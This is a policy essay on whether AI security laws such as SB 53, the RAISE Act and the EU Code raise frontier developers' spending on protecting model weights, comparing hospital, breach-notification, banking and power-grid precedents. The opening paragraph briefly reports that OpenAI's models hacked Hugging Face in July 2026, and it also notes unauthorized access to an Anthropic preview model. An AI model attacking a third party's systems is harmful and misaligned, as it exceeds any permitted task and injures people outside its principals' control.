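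The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had a larger effect than the laws. The costly safeguards that OpenAI described afterwards are the best public evidence that a frontier developer made a large new investment in security. The attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Fear of regulators may have contributed, but OpenAI had an obvious motive of its own after its models had hacked a company that much of the industry does business with.

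An incident at Anthropic shows how rarely the reporting duties would apply. In April 2026 a group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor, but it apparently didn't copy the weights or injure anyone, so none of the three state laws would have required a report, even if all of them had been in force. SB 1047 might have, because it also covered critical failures of a developer's controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it fits best, since its list of safety incidents included the "unauthorized use of a frontier model", subject to a similar test of increased risk. Under the EU Code, Anthropic would have had to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days, but it could have argued that access by a few curious users was not serious, or that a preview for selected partners was not yet on the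 European market.

Anthropic's stock market listing may do more for disclosure than any of the state laws. Under rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company has to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of the weights of the company's best model would almost certainly qualify, even if it hurt nobody. The US attorney general can allow a delay for national security. The rules also require listed companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk, though not what they spend on it. Improvements at Anthropic after 2025 may therefore be partly due to pressure from investors, and not only to SB 53.

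### Hospitals and breach-notification laws

Researchers have studied security laws in other industries for much longer, and their results are mixed. *Proactive versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, 2014) studied American healthcare organisations using a survival model, which estimates how long an organisation goes without a security failure. Organisations that invested in security before a breach later had fewer failures than those that invested in response to one, but the benefit was smaller when outside requirements had pushed the organisation to invest.

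One explanation is that a hospital required to invest in security buys what an inspector will look for, while one that invests voluntarily buys what it needs. RAND had the same worry about checklists for AI developers. Another explanation is that hospitals that invest voluntarily are better run in general, in which case the requirement did no harm. The first explanation would count against the EU Code's list of measures more than against SB 53, which lets a company choose its own. The finding applies only loosely to AI developers, because patient records leak often enough for researchers to count the cases, whereas nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights. It also concerns what the spending achieved, not whether the requirement increased it.

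Laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data is lost are a closer match for the reporting duties. American states adopted these laws at different times, starting with California, so researchers could compare states that had one with states that didn't. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) made this comparison using identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

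That effect is modest, and part of it may have come from consumers who froze their credit after receiving a letter. Raviv Murciano-Goroff (2019) measured investment more directly by checking how up to date companies' web server software was. California's law led companies to run slightly newer software, which suggests they put only a little more effort into security.

The AI laws would probably do less to raise security spending than the older data-breach laws. A company that loses personal data usually has to notify people even if nobody has misused it, and it pays for the letters and loses some of the customers who read them. A developer in California would seldom have to report stolen weights, and the report would stay confidential. The EU Code's five-day rule is closer to the older laws, but its reports are also confidential. But a single theft of weights would matter far more to a developer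 than a lost customer list does to a shop, so even a slightly higher chance of exposure might get its directors' attention.

### Banks and power companies

New York's cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers have applied since 2017, and the department that enforces them now houses DIGIT. The rules must have increased spending somewhat, because firms without multifactor login had to install it, but there does not seem to be a reliable estimate of how much. In a survey by Deloitte and an association of financial companies, firms reported spending 0.48% of their revenue on cybersecurity in 2020, up from 0.34% a year earlier. The survey cannot show that regulation caused the rise, since banks everywhere were facing more attacks.

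Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. If Anthropic spent the same share of its revenue on security as the banks in the survey did in 2020, its security budget would be around $320 million a year. This figure gives a rough sense of scale but doesn't estimate what Anthropic spends, because a bank has thousands of branches and millions of accounts to protect, while a developer has a few extremely valuable files and attracts more capable spies.

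The most useful precedent for SB 53 is the regulation of the American power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes compulsory security standards for power companies and audits them. Its early standards protected only "critical assets". Each company decided which of its assets were critical, and a company that found none was exempt from most of the requirements. In 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 31% of the companies that answered a survey had identified at least one critical asset, and only 29% of those that owned or operated power stations. NERC later replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria, such as the size of a power station.

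Frontier developers are in a similar position when they write their own security plans or decide which attackers they expect, because the company that makes the judgement also pays for the security it calls for. Some power companies may still have honestly believed that nothing they owned was critical to the whole grid, and some developers may honestly believe that spies are not interested in them. The grid's experience suggests that audits alone, like those Illinois will require, don't solve the problem while companies control what the auditor checks. It also suggests a reason for patience, because the grid's standards became stricter after the first version visibly failed. The AI case is harder because a regulated power company can often recover its security costs through the prices its regulator approves, while a developer that slows its research to improve security may lose customers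 to a rival.

### What would show additional spending

To show that a law increased spending, researchers would need yearly figures from before and after the duty began, with spending to protect model weights listed separately from spending to protect customer data. The figures would have to include staff time and delays to research. Researchers would also need to compare developers with similar companies not covered by the law, because security budgets were rising anyway. If a developer's budget grew from $100 million to $180 million in the year after a duty took effect, while the budgets of similar companies outside the law grew by 60%, the developer would probably have spent $160 million without the law. The best estimate of the additional spending would then be $20 million, a quarter of the $80 million increase.

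It is hard to find similar companies to compare, because only a few firms train frontier models and most of them do business in both California and Europe. Meta, which didn't sign the EU Code, could serve as a partial comparison for the companies that did, though Article 55 binds it too. Another approach is to look at measures that a law names and that a company would be unlikely to pay for for commercial reasons, such as the Code's integrity tests for staff. If several signatories introduced these tests within months of August 2025 and Meta didn't, the Code would be the most likely cause. The AI Office may already have much of this information in the unredacted reports that signatories send it, and could publish a count without naming the companies.

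Internal documents would be even better evidence. A budget request that gives a reason, such as "required by Appendix 4" or "requested by the Pentagon", is strong evidence of whether the law mattered. Such documents might emerge in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. A funder could also ask former heads of security, in confidence, which purchases they could justify only because of a law.

The Illinois audit offers the best opportunity to measure the effect of a law on security spending, because audits do not begin until January 2028. Researchers could collect spending figures for 2026 and 2027 and compare them with what developers spend after that. DIGIT in New York could use its power over reporting to ask each of the same companies how much it spends on securing weights, how many staff work on it, and how many people can read the weights.
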